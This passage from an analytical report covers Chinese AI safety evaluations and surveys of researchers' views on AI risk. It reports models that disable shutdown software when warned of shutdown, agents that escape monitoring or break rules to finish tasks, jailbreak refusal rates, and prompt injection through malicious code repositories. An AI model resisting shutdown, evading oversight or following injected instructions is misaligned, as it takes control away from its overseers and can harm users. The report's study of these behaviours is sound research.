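Most models did much worse when harmless machines surrounded the vulnerable one, so a high score on isolated tasks is a poor guide to what a model could do on a real network. No model completed the longest chain. Liu and colleagues tested only models available by the end of January 2026, so their results don't show what later models can do.

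Liu and colleagues wrote that no model succeeded at any defended task, but their results table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 a score of 0.333, or one success in three. They also named Seed-OSS-36B as the worst performer, although Kimi K2 and Grok 4 scored lower in the table. The claim about defended tasks matches the result of an earlier PACEbench paper on seven models, so it may be left over from that work. The models' total scores include the disputed successes. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fall to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2 to about 0.21, but they would still rank first and second. The mistake does not change the main finding, but a government would want to know whether AI can get past a working firewall.

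CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested how readily coding models help people carry out attacks. In July 2025 it released ratings for 15 open models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. In an account of CAICT's fuller report that November, *AI Safety in China* concluded that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced tricks to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

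The refusal rates are clear evidence of weak safeguards. The 32.7% figure is harder to interpret, because the added danger depends on how often the same people would succeed with a search engine alone. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, found CAICT's tests "very intriguing" but pointed out that most of the reported results are anonymous. For example, CAICT reported that a Chinese reasoning model's harmful output rose by 200% under attack but did not name the model, so outsiders cannot check the result or press the developer to fix the problem.

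In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark. Its first results of the year covered only agents that run on a user's own device. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that these agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse malicious tasks. CAICT had not made clear when it would publish full results on the new frontier risks. Companies choose whether to register for the 2026 tests, so those that expect poor results can opt out, and the published results may be better than the industry average.

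### Loss of control and AI agents

By the time anyone observes a real loss of control, it may be too late to respond. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to estimate the risk in advance from smaller tests. Nearly all of them work at Tsinghua University or the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and one co-author, Sören Mindermann, is at Cambridge. They borrowed from theories in psychology and criminology that explain harmful conduct by a combination of motive, ability and weak control, and gave each model a score:

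loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × evasion of monitoring.

The team multiplied the factors instead of adding them, so a very capable model with no harmful motive gets a low score. The numbers come from 29 tests of 13 traits, which include self-preservation, deception and skill at cyberattacks.

To check the score, the team put 13 models, ten Chinese and three American, through 400 simulated cases in which a model pursued a harmful goal under monitoring. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the goal and escaped detection. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 between score and average failure rate. Capability did not explain the pattern. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often. When Alibaba's Qwen models reasoned step by step, they became more capable and their misaligned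 motives grew stronger.

Because the study covers only 13 models, the correlation's 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95 by a standard calculation. Even that is too narrow, since five of the models are versions of Qwen and probably behave alike. When the team compared individual scenarios instead of averages, the correlation fell to 0.57, which means the score accounted for about a third of the variation. The team also built the simulations from the same traits as the tests, one from each factor, so some correlation was likely. The study gives good evidence that cheap tests can replace expensive simulations, but much less evidence that either can predict what will happen outside a laboratory.

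Dong Yinpeng, the study's corresponding author, is chief scientist of Fangcun AI, a Beijing company that ran 34 evaluations of a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in October 2026. According to the Reuters report *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* in The Straits Times, the model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several tests. When warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but this fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The drop suggests that the model was trying to finish its task rather than acting on a fixed drive to survive, although Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise it was in a test.

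Other teams have also found agents that break rules to complete their tasks. Concordia AI describes a 2026 study by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile that gave ten models tasks they could complete only through malicious action. Eight of the ten misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. This figure doesn't estimate everyday behaviour, because models misbehave far more often when they have no honest way to finish a task. Stronger reasoning did not prevent misbehaviour but shifted it from deception towards open rule-breaking, which the models justified. At Fudan, computer scientist Yang Min's team built a system that automatically generates test environments. In its tests, weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what they were doing. Three teams with different methods got broadly similar results, which makes it unlikely that the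 pattern comes from one badly designed test.

### Comparison with American and British testing

British and American government bodies also test models for cyber capability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint assessment, published on 23 July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that compared an open-weight Chinese model, apparently Moonshot's Kimi K3, with leading closed models. Liu and colleagues used PACEbench to make the same kind of comparison. Chinese and British researchers also share some tools. Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 evaluation, for example, used Inspect, free testing software from the British institute.

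PACEbench and METR, an American evaluation group, differ more in their human baselines. PACEbench gives the share of users on a Chinese cybersecurity platform who solved each challenge. That is a reasonable way to rank challenges by difficulty, but the users could be anyone from students to professionals, so a model's success shows only that it solved something most of them did not. METR instead rates tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them, so its results can show that a model can do a job that would take an expert four hours.

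Shanghai AI Lab does well on disclosure. Liu and colleagues published the scoring formula, the limits on attempts and steps, and much of the instruction text for the agent, and many of their test environments come from a public collection. An outside team could therefore rebuild a good part of the experiment, which would be impossible with CAICT's anonymous results and is often impossible when a Western company tests its own unreleased model.

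Thresholds have more practical force in the West because the organisation that sets them often also decides whether to release the model. Zhang and colleagues describe the frontier safety policies of leading developers, in which a company commits to particular safeguards if its model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow such a framework. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI offered their framework as a model for others to adopt, so Alibaba and OpenAI don't have to act on a yellow rating from Shanghai.

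The largest difference is access to models. British and American testers published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot announced it. They did not need Moonshot's permission to study the model because it is open-weight. Chinese researchers who want to study GPT-5.2 or Claude can only send them questions. China also lacks a state institute with a clear mandate to test models before release. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, June 2025) found that CnAISDA, unlike its British and American counterparts, did not appear set up to test frontier models itself.

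None of these countries has worked out how to measure AI safety reliably. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that a growing number of Chinese organisations were doing safety evaluations, but that the science of evaluation was immature both in China and worldwide. This immaturity probably explains the conflicting findings on self-replication better than any difference in national skill, especially since two of those findings came from Chinese laboratories.

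### Originality and influence abroad

A lot of evidence supports the sceptical view that Chinese laboratories mostly run tests that Westerners thought of first. The Fudan team followed a protocol used by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Huang and colleagues began from warning signs that Apollo Research and Anthropic had found, and took most of their 29 tests from existing benchmarks. The 2025 Shanghai AI Lab report opens its discussion of frontier risks by citing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a Cambridge scholar jointly led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which also relies partly on the foreign groups Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis for its data on what models can do.

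CAICT's observations support part of the objection. In its November 2025 report, CAICT noted that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. In a joint test with Ant Group, for example, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories and called this a "new type of content security risk". Such a test can be technically competent without adding anything to knowledge about loss of control.

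Researchers everywhere build on earlier work, and they can take a question from abroad and still give a new answer. The Peking University theory is the best example. Many people had noticed that further training could undo alignment, but Ji and colleagues offered what they considered the first account of a possible mechanism, including the unexpected prediction about rebound. PACEbench corrected a weakness in earlier cyber tests. Huang and colleagues noted that METR and Anthropic had reached a similar combination of means, motive and opportunity at about the same time, which looks more like parallel work than imitation.

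Shanghai AI Lab has studied "misevolution", in which agents pick up unsafe habits as they add to their own memory and tools. Liu and colleagues tested whether a simple safety reminder would protect agents that use code from malicious online repositories. The reminder cut the rate of successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 95% to 3%, but on ByteDance's Doubao only from 88% to 83%. A developer who tried the reminder on one model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about another.

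There are signs of uptake abroad, most of them modest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites version 1.5 of the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, along with practical guidance on agent safety from CAICT and Tencent Cloud. Zhang and colleagues, who include researchers at Williams College and Oxford, discuss the framework in proposals for Chinese regulation. A Tsinghua University web page listing the 2025 Shanghai report under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) claims that international AI safety institutions have adopted it, without naming any. Citations show that foreign researchers know the work exists, but it would be stronger evidence if a British or American institute ran PACEbench on an unreleased model, or a Western developer changed its alignment training because of the Peking University results.

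### Access to models and computing power

Limited access restricted what Liu and colleagues could test when they studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. They let agents join an online forum for AI agents for 48 hours, then tested whether the notes the agents had rewritten for themselves made models easier to attack. If anything, the models resisted attacks slightly better afterwards. Two of the four improved by 3.33 percentage points, or one attack out of 30. All four were open Chinese models. The researchers left out the leading closed models because of "practical constraints", so the experiment cannot show whether the strongest agents would have behaved the same way.

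Although both companies are Chinese, Fangcun received no money, free computing resources or non-public access from DeepSeek. It tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the public interface. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, pointed out in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that OpenAI and Anthropic work with outside safety organisations. He also argued that open-weight models allow more outside scrutiny than closed ones. This is true, but it is also a sales argument for Chinese models.

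The effect of limited computing power depends on the experiment. Sending a few thousand test questions to a commercial model is cheap, and a university group can do it as well as a large company. Retraining a model with hundreds of billions of parameters under many different conditions is expensive, but confirming the Peking University theory at the largest scale would require it. Publication lags are a further problem. By the time Huang and colleagues released their results on DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 in November 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 and Kimi K3 were already out.

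These limits affect what Chinese researchers can be expert in. They are well placed to study how safety training fails inside open models, including those that much of the world downloads, but they have far less chance to find out how an unreleased American model behaves.

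## Surveys of and interviews with researchers

None of the main surveys and interview studies of AI researchers is both recent and representative of those who work in China. The international surveys mostly classify researchers by where they earned their first degree, so a Beijing graduate who works for Google in California counts as Chinese. The surveys inside China mainly reached students, or mixed students with scholars.

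### Forecasts of human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the combined answers, the chance of this happening within 45 years was 50%.

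Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. The gap was slightly wider between China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, which had medians of 28 and 76 years. North American forecasts were still nearly three times as long as Asian ones after Grace and colleagues controlled for years in the field, citations, gender and question format.

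The gap was much smaller for some specific jobs. The table gives the number of years from 2016 until respondents thought machines could take over these jobs.

| What machines could do | First degree in Asia | First degree in North America | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 30 | 74 | 44 |
| Every occupation | 104.2 | 168.6 | 64.4 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 |
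| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 | 10.2 |
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 |

These answers are inconsistent. The Asia-educated group expected machines to do every task within 30 years but to replace AI researchers only after 109 years, although AI research is itself a task. The North American answers are inconsistent in the same way. Different people answered some of the questions, but that alone could hardly explain such a large difference. Many respondents probably didn't take "every task" literally, and part of the 44-year gap between the regions may come from different readings of that abstract phrase. Some of the gap looks like real optimism, since the Asian forecast for shop workers was half as long as the North American one.

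Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the third survey in October 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They emailed people who had published at six leading venues in 2022. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. Respondents now gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. The gap had probably shrunk since 2016, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the 2016 figure compared Asia with North America alone, and European forecasts had fallen between the two.

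The 11-year difference between regions is also smaller than the effect of changing the question's format. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how likely the event was by certain future years, and their combined answer put the 50% point 34 years away. They asked the other half in which year the event would reach certain probabilities, which put the 50% point 17 years away. Both formats are ways of asking for the same information, so the 11-year regional difference is weak evidence of a deep disagreement.

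Payment may have affected who replied. A pilot had shown that a $50 reward raised the response rate substantially, so Grace and colleagues offered it to everyone. But in some countries the payment service allowed only a donation to charity, which gave researchers there less reason to take part.

AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The 50% date moved earlier again, to 2042. The researchers warned that the sample probably has too few people from frontier companies, which now publish less at these venues.

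Portfolio reports only worldwide results, which don't show whether the regional gap has closed. Respondents answered the month before DeepSeek released R1, so the survey also can't show how the release affected expectations in China.

### Estimates of the danger

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are poor evidence of whether researchers fear it, since someone can expect it soon and welcome it. AI Impacts asks about danger separately. In 2023, one group of respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A second group estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting specifically from humans' inability to control advanced AI, giving a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.

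Respondents gave the second scenario a higher probability than the first, even though it is one way for the first to happen and so can't be more likely. This may be because a specific story is easier to imagine. The same pattern appeared in 2022. Because of this inconsistency, the medians don't measure the probability to within a few percentage points, but they are still good evidence that many researchers take the possibility seriously.

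In the fourth survey, the median answer to the general question rose to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%. These figures, like those from 2023, combine all respondents, so they don't show whether researchers in China and researchers elsewhere gave similar or very different answers.

Researchers are also divided about how fast AI should develop. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 which global rate of progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower rate, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a newer poll, which the publication Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Almost 40% of the 103 AI researchers polled wanted the development of the most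 advanced systems to slow down. The poll does not show that support for slowing down has risen, because it asked a different question and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points.

A study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries about a wider range of dangers, according to GlobeNewswire's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which participants rate each risk anonymously, see how their peers reasoned and revise their ratings, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains. After three rounds in late 2025, the panel judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if current trends continue. It judged that five risks would stay above 10% with cost-effective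 precautions.

"Catastrophe" here can mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A large cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone, so these probabilities are weak evidence about extinction. The panel's 272 members came from 37 countries, but 236 of them could have been American, with one member from each of the other 36 countries. Inferring Chinese opinion would require knowing how many members worked in China and how they voted, and the two summaries give results only for the panel as a whole.

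### Trust in Chinese companies

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey from September and October 2019 that covered researchers' trust in organisations, including Chinese developers. The survey team contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at the two conferences that AI Impacts had used in 2016, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent imagined that five organisations, chosen at random, could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI, and rated how much they trusted each to do so in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

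Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba scored significantly lower than every American company on the list except Facebook. The question was about whose interests a company would serve, so the result is not evidence that researchers thought Chinese engineers were less competent at safety. The list also predates today's leading Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek.

Few of the people giving these ratings worked in China. In the appendix to a preprint of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that 39% of respondents earned their first degree in Asia but only 12% worked there. They asked only people who did research in the United States or China to rate the American and Chinese militaries, and ten of the 126 ratings came from researchers in China. The finding that AI researchers distrust Chinese technology companies is therefore mostly about researchers in North America and Europe.

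Respondents with a first degree from China trusted both Chinese and Western companies more than American graduates did, and distinguished less between the two. Simple loyalty to one's own side doesn't seem to explain this pattern. It could reflect a more favourable view of technology companies in general, or the fact that many of these respondents had chosen to build careers abroad.

The same survey gives a rare comparison of what China-educated and US-educated researchers worry about. Respondents rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully over the following ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). The table gives mean ratings for six of the issues, with the number of respondents in brackets.

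| Issue | First degree in China | First degree in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values | 2.53 (23) | 2.19 (31) |
| Critical failures of AI systems | 2.58 (22) | 2.57 (43) |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 2.57 (25) | 2.41 (38) |
| Risks from US-China competition over AI | 2.26 (17) | 1.90 (39) |
| Cyberattacks using AI | 2.17 (23) | 2.34 (38) |
| AI surveillance | 2.10 (27) | 2.50 (30) |

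The groups are so small that chance could account for most of the differences. The gaps on surveillance and on alignment with human values come closest to statistical significance, but both fall just short by a standard calculation. If anything, the table suggests that three years before ChatGPT, people trained in China cared slightly more about alignment, not less.

### How the mix of respondents changes an average

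Headline figures from these surveys depend on who is in the sample as well as on what people think. Suppose that 50% of researchers in group A and 20% of those in group B agree with some statement about AI risk. A survey reaches 80 people from A and 20 from B. Forty people from A agree and four from B, so the survey reports

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%.

If each group counts equally, the result is

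0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%.

Nobody has changed their mind, but support has fallen by nine percentage points.

The right weights depend on what the reader wants to know. If four-fifths of the world's researchers belong to group A, 44% describes researchers as a whole. If the two groups are the same size and B is harder to reach, 35% is the better estimate. A government that wants to know whether it could agree on a policy with the other country's experts needs the separate figures, 50% and 20%, rather than an average.

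Weighting cannot add information that the survey failed to collect. The 20% for group B comes from four people out of 20, and its margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. If all 20 live in A's country, their views may also differ from those of B's researchers at home. If only 10% of the researchers at home would have agreed, equal weights should give 30%, but the survey data could not show this.

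The 2019 trust survey has the same limitation. It included almost no researchers working in China, and giving more weight to its China-educated respondents could not make up for this, because most of them had left the country.

### Surveys inside China

Zeng Yi, who also co-led the World Internet Conference report, runs the Center for Long-term AI, a research organisation in Beijing that carried out at least two surveys on advanced AI. *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024) summarises the results in an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank.

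One survey asked students and young and middle-aged scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI" (强人工智能), a term that covers artificial general intelligence, human-level AI and superintelligence. Of the respondents, 76% thought that people could achieve it, but most did not expect it before 2050. Corvino and Li add that around 90% expected it only "after 2120". That date is much later than the other figures suggest, so the claim needs confirmation from the original survey.

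Even without the 2120 figure, the result contrasts with the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which China-educated respondents gave a median of 28 years, or about 2044. The Center's survey used a vaguer term, came out seven years later, and sampled different people. Researchers who publish at top international conferences, many of whom have moved abroad, may be more confident about AI than students and scholars in China. If so, the early forecasts of "Asian" respondents in international surveys are a poor guide to opinion in Chinese laboratories.

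The Center's other survey asked a Chinese sample about the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments. Of the respondents, 27.4% supported a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65% supported a six-month pause in all research on large models. A much larger share, 90.81%, supported requiring every large model used in social services to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance. Most respondents evidently supported safety rules without supporting a pause, although a framework is also easier to endorse when its contents are unspecified. Corvino and Li's summary gives no sample size or response rate for either survey, so it is hard to judge how reliable the percentages are.

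Corvino and Li ran their own survey from 18 to 20 April 2024. They collected 1,028 valid responses, 518 from Peking University and 510 from Tsinghua, through online forums open only to each university's current students. Participants received a small payment. Because anyone on the forums could take part, the survey has no conventional response rate, and students interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

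Eighty percent of respondents agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. Most (85.3%) favoured government regulation of AI. Thirty-five percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. That level of support is close to the Center's result, where about a third favoured one of the two kinds of pause.

The students also responded to the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". About 61% disagreed, which Corvino and Li interpreted as meaning that they thought cooperation was necessary. But students who expected AI to be unsafe with or without cooperation would also have disagreed. There were probably few such students, since so few expected more harm than good, but 61% is still an upper limit on the share who believed that safety requires cooperation.

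The students ranked AI last among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Only 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, although half expected it to become more intelligent than humans. US adults also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, asked them an almost identical question in 2023. When the Chinese students chose the AI risk that worried them most, existential risk was the second most common choice.

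Students' top risk was surveillance and loss of privacy, with 27%. Fear of the authorities might have led them to give safe answers, because they had to supply their WeChat IDs to receive payment, and their strong support for regulation and international cooperation matched official policy. But surveillance was a less obviously safe choice, which is some reassurance that they were not just repeating the government's line.

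Corvino and Li surveyed students rather than experts, and did not limit the survey to those who study AI. The results are therefore better evidence of the opinions that surround young Chinese researchers than of what specialists conclude after years of research. The survey also predates DeepSeek's rise, and the comparison surveys of Americans were about a year older.

In a January 2022 Ipsos survey of the general public, 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, the highest share of any country polled, compared with 35% of Americans. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the size of the gap may have changed. In American polls from 2023, between 51% and 61% of respondents supported a pause in some AI development, while support for regulation ranged from 55% to 82% depending on the wording. Public opinion is also a poor substitute for expert opinion. On the 0-to-3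 scale that Zhang and colleagues used, the American public rated its trust in the US military at 1.56, while AI researchers working in the United States rated theirs at 0.73.

### Interviews about AI that does AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. The interviews were about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Twenty researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The usual reasons were that it would make every other risk arrive sooner and that institutions could not adapt in time.

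The agreement among 20 of the 25 participants (80%) cannot be generalised to AI researchers as a whole, because people who had thought hard about the question were much more likely to be in the study. Field and colleagues found seven participants through papers on subjects such as self-improvement and eight through workshops on related topics. The other ten came through referrals and personal connections, including contacts from a training programme for alignment researchers. This selection is reasonable for a project that collects arguments, and Field and colleagues did not claim to have measured a consensus. They did not check whether a second person would have classified the interviews in the same way.

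For China, the bigger limitation is the study's definition of a frontier AI company, which includes only xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All five have American owners, although DeepMind has its headquarters in London. An engineer at DeepSeek or Alibaba would not have counted as a frontier-company researcher, so the study cannot be used to compare insiders in China and the United States.

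Field and colleagues report "widespread skepticism" in China about an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-sustaining growth in AI capability. They call their international evidence speculative, and some of it came second-hand from participants with exposure to Chinese research communities. One of these participants, a professor from China, had posted about the idea on the social network Weibo and said of the response that "people don't think it's possible". The professor added that Chinese AI companies focus on applications and making money.

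Replies on Weibo are evidence about the platform's users, few of whom are likely to be AI researchers. The Chinese professor who was this study's main source on Chinese scepticism took the scenario seriously. Elsewhere in the interviews, the professor predicted that companies would try to remove humans from AI research "by all means" once people became the bottleneck, and worried that researchers would become irrelevant.

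The European evidence is also thin. Field and colleagues describe several European perspectives, particularly from Germany and Britain, as sceptical in much the same way. A doctoral student contrasted them with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". If both Chinese and European researchers are doubtful, researchers in California may be the unusual group, and it would be odd to look for a specifically Chinese explanation for the doubt.

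The interviews suggest that where researchers work, rather than their nationality, could explain the difference. Staff at the five companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said that they had seen progress up close and that their leaders encouraged discussion of the subject. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one doctoral student said that people who raised such scenarios risked looking like crackpots. Sceptics replied that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Universities do most of China's frontier safety research, so Chinese experts could sound more sceptical than American ones simply because more of them are academics. Interviews with both professors and company staff in China would help to separate the effects of nationality and workplace.

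A second set of interviews draws on an even narrower group. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed 22 people and had released 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported on them. All 12 worked or had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Several spoke openly about human extinction, and one put the chance at about half. Palisade acknowledged that it had recruited through its own contacts and that safety staff were overrepresented. The recordings show that there is serious alarm inside these companies, but not how common it is, and they leave out Chinese developers.

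### The missing survey of Chinese researchers

None of the studies above is a recent, representative survey of AI researchers in China, though one may exist in Chinese. These studies are therefore not good evidence that Chinese researchers are less worried about extinction than Americans, or that they are just as worried. Corvino and Li wrote in 2024 that public data on what people in China think about AI were rare.

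AI Impacts might be able to fill part of the gap from its existing data. Zhang and colleagues showed that surveyors can find out where respondents work as well as where they studied. If a tenth of the 1,580 people in the fourth survey worked in China, those 158 researchers would be enough to estimate a percentage to within about eight points, if they were typical of their colleagues. They might not be, because the sample would still miss people who publish only in Chinese and company staff who do not publish.

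A new survey would have to reach those people and ask them in Chinese, where the ambiguity of *anquan* would affect any question about "AI safety". Corvino and Li had a similar difficulty with "transformative AI", which they replaced with "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能) because a literal translation did not work. It would be better to describe a specific event, such as an AI system that its operators can no longer shut down, and ask how likely it is.

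In a survey of researchers in China, confidentiality would be a harder problem than translation. Respondents could probably estimate the odds of losing control of an AI system without much political risk. They would have far more reason to be careful if asked whether they trusted the Chinese government or military, and a promise of anonymity might not reassure them if the survey paid them through a personal account.

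## What Chinese scientists and governance scholars say in public

Without a representative survey of AI researchers in China, evidence of what they believe comes largely from speeches, articles and signed statements. Some very senior people in China say publicly that humanity could lose control of AI. Others consider the danger remote, or worry more about access to the technology and American dominance of it. Public statements can't show how common each view is, because neither the people who speak nor those who invite, translate and quote them are a random sample.

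### Warnings of loss of control and extinction

Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, has given one of the bluntest warnings. In a speech quoted by Singer and colleagues, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought the destruction could come from the nature of the technology or from malicious people. His certainty can't be compared with the 5% or 10% that researchers give in surveys, because he was describing what would happen without precautions, while their estimates allow for the chance that people act.

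*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects several other warnings. In 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University, compared AI with nuclear technology and said that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences suggested, also in 2023, that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants. He asked why it should be kind to humans if they are unkind to other forms of life. Zeng sees human conduct as the main obstacle to living with AI, and testing models would not correct that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Yao, Zhang and Zeng among its contributors.

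Some Chinese scientists warned about AI before ChatGPT was released. Fang Binxing, who directs a national cybersecurity laboratory at Guangzhou University, wrote in 2020 that AI systems willing to harm people to defend their own "right to survive" would bring disaster. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. Both statements describe what would follow from a development that the writers may or may not have expected.

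At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, argued that AI was already showing a capacity to improve itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. Zheng said that once AI controlled its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". American developers also make this argument about recursive self-improvement. Zheng added that a company or country that hurried to deploy AI might gain a temporary advantage, but would probably make its systems harder to explain and oversee.

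The warning attracted attention because Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials, about AI that April, and had not spoken publicly about frontier AI safety before. But only one slide of his talk covered safety and governance, and the rest was about AI systems that understand goals and make plans. His speech is good evidence that an adviser with access to China's leaders takes loss of control seriously. It doesn't show that he gave the Politburo the same warning or considers loss of control the most important thing about AI.

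### Governance scholars

Xue Lan of Tsinghua treats the danger as a problem of cooperation between states. In a 2024 article in *Science*, he, Yao and others warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He also led the drafting of a paper, published by several Chinese institutions in July 2024, that described AI safety as a global public good. Every country benefits when someone prevents an AI disaster, including countries that did nothing to help, so each is tempted to leave the work to others.

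Two months later, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice used the same phrase in a joint statement. Xue signed it, so the idea may have spread from China to the West, although public goods are a standard concept in economics and someone else could easily have proposed it. Chinese officials use a similar phrase to mean something different. When Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025 that AI should be an international public good, he was talking about sharing the technology with poorer countries. Wider access can conflict with safety because it makes powerful models harder to keep from criminals.

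In a February 2025 newspaper article, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who leads a security research centre at Tsinghua, urged the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their political tensions. She also defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who has warned that releasing increasingly powerful models openly could be catastrophic. Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems, and she is probably right on both points.

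Other Chinese experts put different problems first. Yu Xiaohui, head of CAICT, warned in July 2025 that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone could share that fear without believing AI will ever escape human control. Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, argued in 2022 that AI governance needed specialists in law and ethics as well as engineers, because people first had to agree on what "moral" means. Engineers can't align a system with human values until somebody has decided which values, a problem they would face even if AI never became more intelligent than people.

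An interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, covered how experts helped to change China's interim rules on generative AI and where Chinese oversight is limited, according to a summary by ChinAI. The rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report to the government in time. On this account, Chinese researchers' beliefs matter directly for safety, because a researcher who thinks loss of control is science fiction has little reason to report an early sign of it.

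### Doubts about the danger and suspicion of the warnings

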